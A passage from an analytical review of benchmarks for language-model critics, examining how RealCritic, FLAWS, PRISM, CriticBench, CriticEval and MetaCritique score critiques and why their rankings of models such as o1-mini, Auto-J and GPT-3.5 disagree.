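The scoring program may also have sometimes failed to recognise a right answer. SCRIT's training data came from maths problems, yet Qwen's score on MMLU-STEM rose from 42.1 to 64.7 on the mixed set, which accounted for well over half of its average gain. Its score on GPQA fell slightly, from 31.1 to 29.5. The same calculation as before suggests that on MMLU-STEM the trained model corrected more wrong answers and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones, whereas on most of the maths tests it changed more right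 answers to wrong ones. Both improvements on MMLU-STEM could have come from learning to state the chosen option in the expected form or from becoming a better critic of science answers, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

### Whether o1-mini's gains are real

Only o1-mini did better as a critic than when solving directly, and only it gained from self-critique. Both results depend on its average direct-solving score of 59.3, and two of the eight scores in that average look wrong.

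The first is 68.1% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. OpenAI's announcement of the model (2024) reports 85.2% on MMLU, which covers many subjects up to professional level, and 60.0% on the hardest of GPQA's graduate-level questions. Epoch AI's *o1-mini* page gives 62% for the same questions. Neither source has a score for ARC-Challenge, but a model that answers most of those GPQA questions correctly shouldn't miss almost a third of the school-level ones.

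The second is o1-mini's 20.1% on College Math, where the other models scored between 40% and 46%. OpenAI reports that o1-mini scored 90.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI found that it scored 89% on the hardest MATH problems. It would be strange for such a model to score about half as much as the others on university textbook maths.

These two tests are also where self-critique helped o1-mini most. It gained 24 points on College Math, reaching about 44%, and 19.4 points on ARC-Challenge, reaching about 87.5%. That College Math score is within the range of the other models' direct scores.

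Badly formatted answers would explain all of this. o1-mini might solve a problem correctly but write "the answer is C" without the box that the prompt asks for, so the scoring program would find no answer and mark it wrong. In self-critique, the model would then approve its own correct solution and repeat the answer, this time in a box. The benchmark would record a repair, although nothing was wrong with the solution. Models do sometimes leave out the box, as in an example output in the paper that ends with "Answer: 9". The repair rate of 81% on ARC-Challenge also fits this explanation, since it is hard to see why a model would get 84 school science questions wrong and then correct 68 of them on a second look with no new information.

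The evidence is circumstantial, and reading o1-mini's original answers to those 84 questions would settle the matter for ARC-Challenge. But College Math and ARC-Challenge account for all of o1-mini's average gain. A gain of 3.3 points averaged over eight tests is 26.4 points in total, and these two contribute 43.4. On the other six tests, o1-mini therefore had a net loss of 17 points, or nearly three per test, which is well within the range of losses for the other models.

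The comparison with direct solving changes in a similar way. If o1-mini's true direct scores on the two tests matched its self-critique scores, its direct average would be 64.7 instead of 59.3. Its gain from cross-critique would shrink from 6.3 points to 0.9, and self-critique would lower its average by about two points. The benchmark would then offer little support for the claim that reasoning models, unlike older models, can improve their own work by critiquing it.

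*RefCritic* (2025), a paper on training critics, tested self-critique in two stronger reasoning models, QwQ and a DeepSeek-trained model, on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. Compared with a majority vote among several answers, self-critique improved accuracy only a little or reduced it. A majority vote is harder to beat than a single answer, so this is a different test from the one o1-mini passed.

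o1-mini's lead in cross-critique is on firmer ground. Every critic started from the same stored responses there, so a fault in o1-mini's own direct answers couldn't have raised its score. It remains about ten points ahead of GPT-4o, though part of that lead may come from being better at solving the problems.

### Asking where the error is

Requiring more than a right answer can reduce the advantage a critic gains by re-solving the problem. In the SCRIT study, Tang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the critic had to correct the response and identify the first wrong step. They used PRM800K and ProcessBench, two collections of maths solutions with errors marked by people, and scored the critics by balanced F1.

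On the pens problem, this test would distinguish A from B even if both critics arrived at 21.20. A would fail because it places the error in the multiplication, while B and the vaguer C would pass because they place it in the last step.

On RealCritic's mixed set, the SCRIT-trained Qwen was 3.6 points behind o1-mini. On the stricter test, which also requires the critic to locate the error, it was almost 14 points behind, scoring 45.0 to o1-mini's 58.9. The original Qwen scored 37.8. The choice of problems explains part of the difference, but the trained Qwen also fell behind on problems from the same source. On GSM8K problems, it was a point ahead of o1-mini in RealCritic and eight points behind on the stricter test. The two tests use different responses and formulas, so the size of the change is only a rough guide. Still, the change suggests that the trained model is better at producing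 right answers than at finding what was wrong with the old ones.

The researchers' experiments with SCRIT's training data support the same conclusion. Leaving out the step that checks the corrections lowered the average score on RealCritic by 0.8 points and the score on the stricter test by 3.0. The step was meant to remove critiques that approve everything and then reject the final answer. Letting them back in barely changed the score on RealCritic, which grades only the corrected answers.

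The correction can still be a useful signal. *RefCritic* trained two critics without labels for individual steps, using a reward that depended partly on the refinements that followed their critiques. The critics still learned to locate errors, averaging 68 and 77 on ProcessBench and beating most earlier methods, including some that had used such labels. Their critiques also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) for one critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other. The extra length left room for a step-by-step critique, and also for working out the whole solution along the way.

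## Ground truth where there is no answer key

RealCritic can grade corrections automatically because its problems have short, known answers. A research paper has no such answer, a long proof can go wrong at any line, and unit tests catch only some of the faults in a program. Researchers testing critics on this kind of work have tried three substitutes for an answer key: planting errors to see whether the critic finds them, pooling the flaws reported by several reviewers, and having models debate an alleged error and someone settle the dispute.

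### Bugs planted by people

Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries in 2022. McAleese and colleagues later based both the training and testing of their code critic on planted flaws. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, edited it to contain a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Raters could then use the description to judge whether a critique pointed out that particular bug. They agreed far more often on this than on whether a critique was complete or contained nitpicks.

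For the pens problem, a contractor might take a correct solution, replace 28.80 with 7.20 in the last step, and note that the solution now uses the discount as the price. Critique B matches the note, but A doesn't. C only points to the last step, so raters would score it between the other two on their scale from 1 to 7.

Planted bugs are of little use if they are obvious, so the researchers gave the contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from untouched code. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that the editing left no simple giveaway.

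Because longer critiques catch more planted bugs but also invent more, McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control the balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques of the same code and picks the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is a reward model's estimate of how well people would rate the critique, h is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a setting that the user chooses. A low λ gave critiques with two comments on average and a high one gave five. The researchers didn't know which balance would help raters most, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting.

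A high score on planted bugs also may not carry over to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues had a second test set of bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a rater had caught. These were less severe on average and easier for people to find. The trained critic did better relative to ChatGPT on the planted bugs than on the natural ones, and the researchers found that it had learned not to mention kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The natural set is biased too, since it contains only bugs that somebody had already noticed.

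In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests. Critiques from an early version of the model didn't help them significantly. The failing solutions contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the researchers suspect these were too hard for the critic to spot in a single attempt.

Work without a planted error may still contain a real one. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they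 show that a complaint about something other than the planted bug can be right.

### Errors planted by models

People are expensive, particularly if they have to understand a research paper well enough to break it. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models do the planting. They started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference, and ran the same procedure once with GPT 5 and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

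1. The model lists the paper's main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermines the claim.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards edits that announce the error or merely restate a known limitation, and then those that it considers too easy.
4. Another copy reads the altered paper, knowing that it contains an error, and tries to find it. If it succeeds, the researchers discard the error.

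The filters removed most of the errors. GPT 5 wrote 9,154, of which 468 passed and ended up in a paper that could be turned into a PDF. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025, of which 1,287 did. The researchers kept one error per paper in each set, which left 265 papers with a GPT 5 error and 448 with a Gemini error.

The model under test reads the PDF and lists up to ten passages that may contain an error, with the most serious first. It gets credit if any of them matches a passage affected by the planted error. One way to match is to count the words that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one passage into the other, and compute

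similarity = 1 − (number of word edits) / (length of the longer passage).

For example, two 20-word passages that differ by six substitutions have a similarity of 0.7. A passage counts as a match if its similarity is above 0.5 or if a model judge accepts it.

| Model | Passages listed, on average | Found with one guess | With three | With ten | Passages listed per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
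| GPT 5 | 8.5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 22 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 19 |

The last column, calculated from the others, is similar for every model. With ten guesses allowed, GPT 5 found twice as many errors as Gemini, but it also listed more than twice as many passages. With three guesses each, its lead was only 3.5 points. Later guesses should be less accurate than earlier ones, so maintaining the same rate over a longer list still counts in GPT 5's favor.

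The benchmark includes only errors that a strong model had already missed once, so low scores are partly a result of the design, and GPT 5's 39.1% isn't an estimate of how many errors it would find in ordinary papers. The filter is also noisy. GPT 5 found 30.9% of the errors in its own set, although another copy of it had missed all of them. The final test's more lenient matching may explain part of this, and the rest is probably chance variation between attempts. GPT 5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had planted.

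People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid. In the other eight, the edit typically restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. The matching agreed with human judgments in 246 of 253 cases, but Xi and colleagues had first removed 32 cases in which the two human annotators disagreed, and these were presumably the difficult ones.

The matching concerns only the location of the error. A model that quotes the right passage for the wrong reason gets full credit, as critique C would. A high score on FLAWS therefore shows that a model can direct a reviewer to the right place, which is the use Xi and colleagues had in mind, but not that it can explain the problem.

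A model can also lose credit if a paper already contained a serious mistake and the model lists that first, because this uses up one of its guesses and counts as a miss. The researchers chose peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely. But GPT 5 listed more than eight passages per paper, most of them unrelated to the planted error, and nobody checked how many of those contained real mistakes.

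### Many errors in one paper

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested complete reviewing programs instead of single prompts. One of them, OpenAIReview, comes from the Chicago Human+AI Lab and is not affiliated with OpenAI, though it can run on OpenAI's models. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims to detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. The researchers also run it as a public website, so they had some stake in the result.

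The benchmark uses 74 papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics, with errors planted in each. Some are surface errors, which are small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. The others are false claims, broken reasoning and faulty experimental design or analysis. A program finds suitable places for errors, Gemini 3 Flash writes them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removes those that look like typos or aren't errors at all. The generator aims for 20 errors per paper, and all the remaining errors go into the same copy of the paper. The reviewing program gets credit for an error if one of its comments quotes the altered text and a model judge decides that the explanation identifies the same problem. This test is stricter than the one in FLAWS, and C might well fail it.

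These are the shares of errors found on 24 of the papers, with the best model available for each program:

| Program | All errors | Experimental | Claim | Reasoning | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
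| coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 40.0% | 16.0% |

OpenAIReview's summary seems to help with errors that depend on the rest of the paper, but hardly at all with a wrong symbol in a single equation. The reasoning column deserves little weight because all four of its figures are multiples of 10%, as they would be if there were only ten reasoning errors.

The 71.6% can't be compared with the 39.1% on FLAWS because the researchers here kept errors even when a model had found them, set no limit on the number of comments, and tested newer models. The lack of a limit also puts brief reviewers at a disadvantage. A program that writes seven comments on a paper with 20 planted errors will find at most about a third of them. Nguyen and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the low scores of Reviewer3 and coarse, which they say write only five to ten high-priority comments.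 The explanation fits Reviewer3 better than coarse, which averaged 19 comments on the weaker papers in another of their experiments using the same DeepSeek model.

The researchers audited 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that 33 (82.5%) were valid, two weren't errors, and five were ambiguous. With such a small sample, the true share of valid errors could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. This makes high scores hard to interpret. The combined comments from six models running under OpenAIReview covered 83.3% of the planted errors, which the researchers took as a sign that different models notice different things. That may well be true, but a perfect reviewer that objected only to clear errors would also score around 82%, and a program that scores higher may be gaining credit by objecting to things that aren't wrong.

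The benchmark doesn't measure precision, because it would take an expert in the field to tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage is a false alarm or describes a flaw that the paper always had. On the public website, users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model judge classed 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms, 49 as trivial, 43 as unreasonable requests for detail and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, since users didn't vote on 97.5% of the comments. They do suggest that users mind false alarms most, and a recall score doesn't count those.

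High recall may also mean only that the errors were of a kind that models detect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the models that wrote and checked the errors may share tendencies with the models being tested. Gemini and GPT-5.5 may pick out the same errors, and both may overlook mistakes that would worry a geneticist. FLAWS instead keeps errors that a model failed to detect, but that doesn't make them more natural.

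### Pooling what the reviewers found

Using real flaws avoids the problem of artificial ones, but somebody has to list them. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) builds its list from the reviews themselves, using human reviews of 600 recent machine-learning papers and reviews of the same papers by five automated reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite splits each review into separate flaws, checks each one against the paper, and discards those it considers invalid. It then merges the rest into a single list and labels each as critical (such as a faulty proof) or minor (such as a typo). A reviewer's recall is the share of the listed flaws that it reported.

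Human reviews found 31.1% of critical flaws and 25.3% of minor ones. An automated reviewer called Reviewer2 found 64.4% and 47.0%, respectively. The other four systems found between 19.7% and 34.9% of the critical flaws.

These percentages depend on who else contributed to the list. Suppose one reviewer finds flaws a and b and another finds b and c. The list has three flaws, and each reviewer has a recall of 2/3. If a third reviewer adds four more valid flaws, the first two drop to 2/7 even though their reviews haven't changed. A reviewer that reports many flaws therefore raises its own score and lowers everyone else's, as long as the judge accepts them. A flaw that nobody reported isn't on the list, so even a recall of 100% would not show that a reviewer had found every flaw in the paper.

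Fifteen experienced researchers checked the judge's work on 25 papers and agreed with it on whether a flaw was valid in 78.2% of cases. Phan and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.880 for valid flaws and call this strong practical consistency. But a judge that approved every flaw would do equally well if the researchers considered 78.2% of the flaws valid. It would agree with them 78.2% of the time, with a precision of 0.782, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.878. The two reported figures imply that there were almost no flaws that the judge and the researchers both rejected. So the check gives little reason to believe that the judge can recognise invalid criticisms, which it must do to keep false alarms off the list.

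Phan and colleagues report that human and machine reviewers invented only minor flaws, never critical ones. This result may have a similar explanation. It would be reassuring if the judge had assessed severity independently, but a judge that has just dismissed a criticism is unlikely to rate it critical.

PRISM also scores whether a review puts the serious problems first. Each valid flaw has a weight w, which is 2 if it is critical and 1 if it is minor. The weight counts for less the later the flaw appears in the review:

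sum = Σ w / log₂(p + 1),

where p is the flaw's position. Dividing by the sum for the best possible order gives the score. Take a review that reports a broken proof and two typos:

| Order | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, typo, typo | 2 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 3.13 | 1.00 |
| Typo, proof, typo | 1 + 1.26 + 0.50 = 2.76 | 0.88 |
| Typo, typo, proof | 1 + 0.63 + 1.00 = 2.63 | 0.84 |

Even the worst order scores 0.84, and a random order averages 0.91. A review with only one kind of flaw automatically scores 1. The human reviews and the five automated reviewers all averaged between 0.967 and 0.984, and Phan and colleagues conclude that putting critical flaws first is nearly universal. The reviewers seem to beat a random order, but the scale is so compressed that it is hard to say by how much, or to tell one reviewer from another. The score also doesn't account for flaws a review misses, so a review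 that mentions one critical flaw and overlooks nine others still scores 1.

Phan and colleagues used the conferences' decisions as an outside check. The human reviews found significantly more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, but none of the automated reviewers showed a significant difference. Phan and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence that models still lack human judgement. However, conferences base their decisions largely on the human reviews, so the comparison favours those reviews. Nguyen and colleagues used a broader set of signals, including citations, and got a result more favourable to models. When they paired stronger papers with weaker ones, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. They chose papers from the two extremes, which makes the comparison easier.

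### Settling disputes one claim at a time

Unlike planting and pooling, the method in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a list of errors. It is meant for problems so hard that people can't write the questions or check the answers in full. A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a counterexample refutes a particular step. The method therefore counts an answer as correct if no critic can substantiate a specific objection to it. The paper calls such an answer critique-resilient.

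The test is a game between two models. One, the benchmarker, writes a question and its own answer, and every other model may challenge both. A single successful objection disqualifies the question, which stops the benchmarker from winning with questions that are unanswerable or that it can't answer itself. The other model, the answerer, then attempts the question, and the benchmarker either accepts the answer or criticises it. A critique can claim that the answer is incorrect, that it is too obscure to check, or that the question is ill-posed, and it must include evidence, such as a counterexample or the line where the algebra fails.

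The two models may debate the claim for up to five turns each. All the other models then act as judges. Their verdict stands if it is unanimous. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science judge the claim. The benchmarker wins if the answerer gives up or the judges uphold a claim that the answer is incorrect or obscure. The answerer wins if the benchmarker accepts the answer or its critique fails. The researchers drop the item if the question turns out to be ill-posed, the human judges can't decide, or part of the record is missing.

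Suppose the question is how much change Ann gets, and the answerer gives 42.80. If the benchmarker submits critique B, the judges can check that 7.20 is the discount, and the benchmarker wins. If it submits critique A, the judges check and reject its claim that 12 × 3 is 38, and the answerer wins. The wrong answer then counts as correct because the only critique submitted against it was wrong.

Marro and colleagues ran the game with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the others tried to answer it, for a total of 352 questions and 2,464 attempts. The researchers turned the results into ratings with the formula

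P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ)),

where β is the answerer's strength and θ the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the answerer wins half the time, and when β is one unit higher, it wins 73% of the time. The ratings of answerers agreed well with existing competition benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Judging also proved to be much easier than answering. When Marro and colleagues let even GPT-3.5 replace the human judges, the ranking hardly changed.

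A model can earn a high rating with wrong answers if the critics in the game fail to prove them wrong. To estimate how often wrong answers survive, the researchers looked for surviving answers to the same question that contradict each other. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.2%) were contradictory, so at least one answer in each of those must be wrong. The share was 14 to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgement of which answers conflict, and they miss cases where two models make the same mistake and every critic overlooks it. Strong models agree more often, but that could be because they are right or because they share a misconception.

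The game is also a weaker measure of critics than its name suggests. The benchmarker's rating combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors in the answers. An answer may go unchallenged because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and the result is the same either way. Marro and colleagues considered separate ratings for question writers and critics but dropped the idea for this reason. The rating doesn't fully penalise false claims either, because a critique wins if the judges uphold one serious error it alleges, whatever else it claims. The judges could reject critiques for making too many claims, but none did.

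The verdicts can change, unlike an answer key. Researchers can later run stronger critics on the same questions, and those critics may find mistakes in answers that count as correct today.

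## Where the benchmarks disagree about the same critics

By early 2024, several teams had trained small open models specifically to write critiques, including Auto-J and UltraCM, which have 13 billion parameters each. Whether this training made them better critics than a general chat model such as GPT-3.5 depends on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues reported that both beat GPT-3.5, and took this as proof that critique training works. Sun and colleagues ranked Auto-J just above GPT-3.5 and UltraCM just below it. On CriticEval, Lan and colleagues found both well behind GPT-3.5.

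The three teams worked separately, and the table below puts their published results side by side. "CriticBench" is the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, and the range for GPT-3.5 covers its three prompts. The last column is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between a critic's ratings of responses and people's. (GPT-3.5's 51.44 appears twice by coincidence.)

| Critic | MetaCritique, claim precision | MetaCritique, claim recall | MetaCritique, F1 | CriticBench, F1 | CriticEval, mark for feedback | CriticEval, ratings |
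|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | 76.43 | 70.65 | 71.14 | 65.29 | 4.21 | 36.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.79 | 64.27 | 68.72 | 51.44–69.94 | 5.21 | 51.44 |
| UltraCM-13B | 73.64 | 66.77 | 67.79 | 61.11 | 4.12 | 21.51 |
| People | 83.19 | 60.65 | 64.02 | – | 5.61 | 67.69 |
| SelFee-13B | 69.56 | 51.05 | 54.22 | – | – | – |

The rows are less comparable than they look because the teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, the people in the fourth row are two different groups, and the tasks, responses and prompts differ. The table can therefore suggest why the benchmarks disagree, but it can't show how much each cause contributes. Measuring that would require a study that ran the same versions of the same critics on every benchmark and reported the rank correlations. The critics are also years out of date, so the results are now more useful for understanding the benchmarks than for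 choosing a critic.

### How far two of the rankings agree

CriticBench and CriticEval have ten critics in common, going by the models' names. Eight of them are general chat models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8×7b instruct, three sizes of LLaMA-2 chat and two of Vicuna. These are the rank correlations between the eight models' scores on the two benchmarks, calculated from the published results:

| Prompt on CriticBench | With CriticEval's marks for feedback | With CriticEval's ratings |
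|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Analysis and verdict | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| With worked examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With worked examples, the two benchmarks agree well. Much of this agreement comes from easy distinctions, since GPT-4 is first and Vicuna-7B last in every ranking. With only eight models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Three of the six figures fall short of that and could be due to chance.

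Two models cause most of the disagreement under the other prompts. Mixtral ranks second or third on CriticEval but sixth on CriticBench. LLaMA-2-7b chat ranks seventh on CriticEval but fourth on CriticBench. Adding Auto-J and UltraCM also weakens the agreement. When the other eight models are given worked examples, adding these two lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.80 for the marks and to 0.68 for the ratings.

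### How readily a critic objects

CriticBench's F1 depends heavily on how often a critic objects, whereas a rank correlation is unaffected by it. Suppose people rate three responses 6, 3 and 1 out of 7, and a lenient critic rates them 7, 6 and 5. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is perfect. If the critic had to call each response correct or incorrect, it might approve all three, and its verdict recall would be zero. Mixtral may be lenient in this way, though the published scores don't show how often it objected.

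The opposite habit, objecting too often, could explain some of Auto-J's success on CriticBench. A critic that objected to every response would get an F1 score of 68.1 there, higher than Auto-J or UltraCM. One that objected to a random 89% of responses would match Auto-J, and one that objected to a random 75% would match UltraCM. The two models probably weren't objecting at random, but their F1 scores don't rule it out.

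Whether Auto-J beats GPT-3.5 also depends on GPT-3.5's prompt. Lin and colleagues list Auto-J's score of 65.29 under the prompt that asks for an analysis and a verdict, where GPT-3.5 scored 51.44. GPT-3.5 scored 59.88 with worked examples, and it beat Auto-J with 69.94 when it gave a verdict without any analysis. The first comparison matches the two models' tasks most closely, because Auto-J also writes a critique, from which the researchers extracted the verdict with a fixed rule. But a comparison of how well the models can tell right from wrong should include GPT-3.5's best prompt.

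The benchmarks disagree about whether worked examples help critics. Lin and colleagues call them "always the better choice", although five of the ten models they tested with all three prompts did better when asked only for a verdict. Lan and colleagues found that examples made critics worse. When the number of examples rose from zero to five, the correlation between InternLM2-20B's ratings and people's fell from 69.86 to 61.72, and a small Llama 3 model's fell from 61.34 to 50.11. The results may differ because examples show a critic how readily to object. This can raise an F1 score a lot but does little for a correlation.

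### Correct responses and unfamiliar tasks

Every response in MetaCritique's test collection has a flaw, whereas CriticEval also includes correct responses, and these are where Auto-J does worst. The table shows the average marks for feedback by the quality of the response:

| Response | Auto-J | UltraCM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5's lead over Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.87 | 4.07 | 5.80 | 0.93 |
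| Medium quality | 4.38 | 3.88 | 4.73 | 0.35 |
| High quality | 4.24 | 3.07 | 4.63 | 0.39 |
| Correct | 3.10 | 4.84 | 6.04 | 2.94 |

GPT-3.5's overall lead of 1.00 shrinks to about 0.56 without the correct responses. The same pattern is weaker in CriticEval's development set, a separate collection of responses, where GPT-3.5 leads by 0.42 to 1.04 on the flawed responses and by 2.20 on the correct ones.

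A critic that finds fault with everything would probably get a low mark on correct responses. That habit also fits Auto-J's score on CriticBench. MetaCritique's collection would hardly penalise it, because an objection to a flawed response is at least partly right. UltraCM doesn't fit this explanation, since it gets its highest mark on correct responses. It also scored below GPT-3.5 on MetaCritique, though by less than a point.

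The choice of tasks matters too. MetaCritique excludes code, and on CriticEval Auto-J does particularly badly when it has to criticise a program using the result of running it (2.68, against GPT-3.5's 4.47). Question answering and summarisation are the two tasks that both benchmarks cover by name. On these, the marks are closer:

| Task on CriticEval | Auto-J | UltraCM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
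| Summarisation, test set | 5.59 | 6.36 | 6.06 |
| Summarisation, development set | 5.60 | 5.66 | 5.61 |
| Question answering, test set | 5.26 | 5.56 | 6.02 |
| Question answering, development set | 5.21 | 5.60 | 6.30 |

On summarisation, the three critics score almost the same in the development set, and UltraCM comes first in the test set. GPT-3.5 still leads clearly on question answering. So the choice of responses and the choice of tasks can explain much of CriticEval's gap between GPT-3.5 and Auto-J, but neither choice puts Auto-J ahead.

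### Learning to sound like the reference

Auto-J's lead on MetaCritique comes entirely from recall. It covers 6.4 points more of the claims in the reference critiques than GPT-3.5 does, but its precision is 4.4 points lower. Someone who cares more about avoiding false claims than about avoiding omissions would choose GPT-3.5 based on the same results.

GPT-4 writes MetaCritique's references, and Auto-J and UltraCM were trained on critiques written by GPT-4, according to Lan and colleagues. Both models may therefore have learned which points GPT-4 tends to raise, and both beat GPT-3.5 on recall.

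This can't be the whole explanation, because CriticEval's references also started as GPT-4 drafts, so Auto-J should have had a similar advantage there. The results may differ because the benchmarks treat false claims differently. If critique B of the pens problem also said that 12 × 3 is 38, three of its four claims would be true and it would still cover the whole reference, giving it an F1 of 0.86. A judge scoring the whole critique could take off much more, as GPT-4 did when it gave a 4 to the critique that accepted "flute" as a translation of "clarinet". For this reason, Auto-J's lower precision may have reduced its score more on CriticEval. Scoring both critics against references written by people, or by a model from another company, would show how much their training on GPT-4's critiques helps.

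The 2.4-point lead on MetaCritique may also not reflect a real difference in quality. If the leaderboard used the 100 responses in the test collection, and if the F1 of single critiques varies by about 20 points (a rough guess), each average has a standard error of about two points, so the lead could easily be chance. GPT-4's labels add further uncertainty. Human-written critiques average 64.02 on the leaderboard, which uses those labels, but 58.24 when people label the claims. An error that raised every critic's score equally wouldn't change the ranking, but one that varied slightly with the critic's style could.

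On CriticEval, Auto-J appears to be better than GPT-3.5 at choosing between two responses but worse at explaining the choice, so its rank depends on which of these is scored. On the test set, Auto-J picks the better response in both orders 49.33% of the time, compared with 40.67% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 gives Auto-J's explanations a lower average score (4.63 to 4.92). The development set shows the same split, with Auto-J ahead on choices (46.22% to 36.44%) and behind on explanations (4.69 to 5.08). UltraCM does not share Auto-J's advantage on choices, scoring 38.00% on the test set, slightly below GPT-3.5.

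### Whether people write better critiques than models

MetaCritique ranks human-written critiques below those of three of the four models. CriticEval appears to rank them above those of every model, because it sets the score of its reference critiques at 8, while GPT-4, the best critic overall, averages 7.84 for feedback. Lan and colleagues also write that GPT-4 slightly underperforms their "human-annotated critiques".

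The two benchmarks cover different kinds of critique, because CriticEval's references are revised GPT-4 drafts. Their score of 8 also comes from the judge's instructions and was not measured. To test whether the references deserve it, people would have to score them mixed in with the other critiques, all unlabelled.

The critiques that people wrote for CriticEval without a draft are a better match for MetaCritique's human critiques. They averaged 5.61, far below GPT-4 but above GPT-3.5, Auto-J and UltraCM. Among the critics that both benchmarks scored, excluding SelFee, people therefore rank last on MetaCritique and first on CriticEval.

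Human critiques rank low on MetaCritique largely because they are short. Those in its test collection make less than half as many claims as the reference critiques. Even if every human claim were true and covered a different reference claim, recall would be only 47% and F1 only 64%. Higher scores are possible because a human claim sometimes covers more than one reference claim.

The way that MetaCritique averages its scores also works against people. It calculates an F1 for each critique and then takes the mean, which penalises uneven work. Two critiques with perfect precision and recalls of 20% and 100% have F1 scores of 33 and 100, for a mean of 67. Averaging precision and recall first and combining them afterwards gives 75. Doing the same with the leaderboard changes the human result more than any other:

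| Critic | Published F1 | F1 of the average precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 71.14 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.72 | 71.6 |
| People | 64.02 | 70.2 |
| UltraCM | 67.79 | 70.0 |
| SelFee | 54.22 | 58.9 |

People now score about the same as UltraCM, and they trail GPT-3.5 by 1.4 points instead of 4.7. Both ways of averaging are reasonable. The published one suits a user who needs every critique to be good, while the other comes closer to measuring how many sound points a critic makes over a whole batch.

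The mix of tasks probably explains why people beat GPT-3.5 on CriticEval. Length can't, because brief critiques lose marks there too. The human average of 5.61 covers all nine tasks, while GPT-3.5 averages 5.90 on the five language tasks and 4.34 on maths and code. If people did about equally well on both groups, they would trail GPT-3.5 on the language tasks, as they do on MetaCritique, and lead overall only because of maths and code.

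## Whether a high critique score predicts a better correction

MetaCritique's F1 and CriticEval's mark out of ten both rate the text of a critique. Someone who wants better responses also needs to know whether higher-scoring critiques lead to better corrections. RealCritic avoids this question by scoring the correction itself, but it gives credit to critics that solve the problem from scratch.

This question covers three claims of increasing strength. The first is that better critiques lead to better corrections on average. The second is that a benchmark ranks critics by usefulness, so a developer can pick the top one. The third is that a critique score predicts how much a particular corrector will gain. Better critiques could help on average even if a benchmark misranked two similar critics, and a ranking that holds for most correctors could fail for the small model a developer uses.

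### The benchmarks' own evidence

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise flawed responses using critiques that MetaCritique had scored higher or lower. GPT-4 and human judges tended to find the revisions based on higher-scored critiques better. Each comparison kept the response and the corrector the same, so only the critique can explain a consistent difference.

However, the higher- and lower-scored critiques may differ mainly in whether they find a flaw. Every response in the test collection has one, so a critique that approves the response gives the corrector nothing to fix. If many of the lower-scored critiques approved the response, the verdicts alone would have predicted the result. GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, so high-scoring critiques tend to make the points GPT-4 would make, which GPT-4 may find easiest to act on. A weaker corrector from another company would be a harder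 test of whether the score predicts better corrections.

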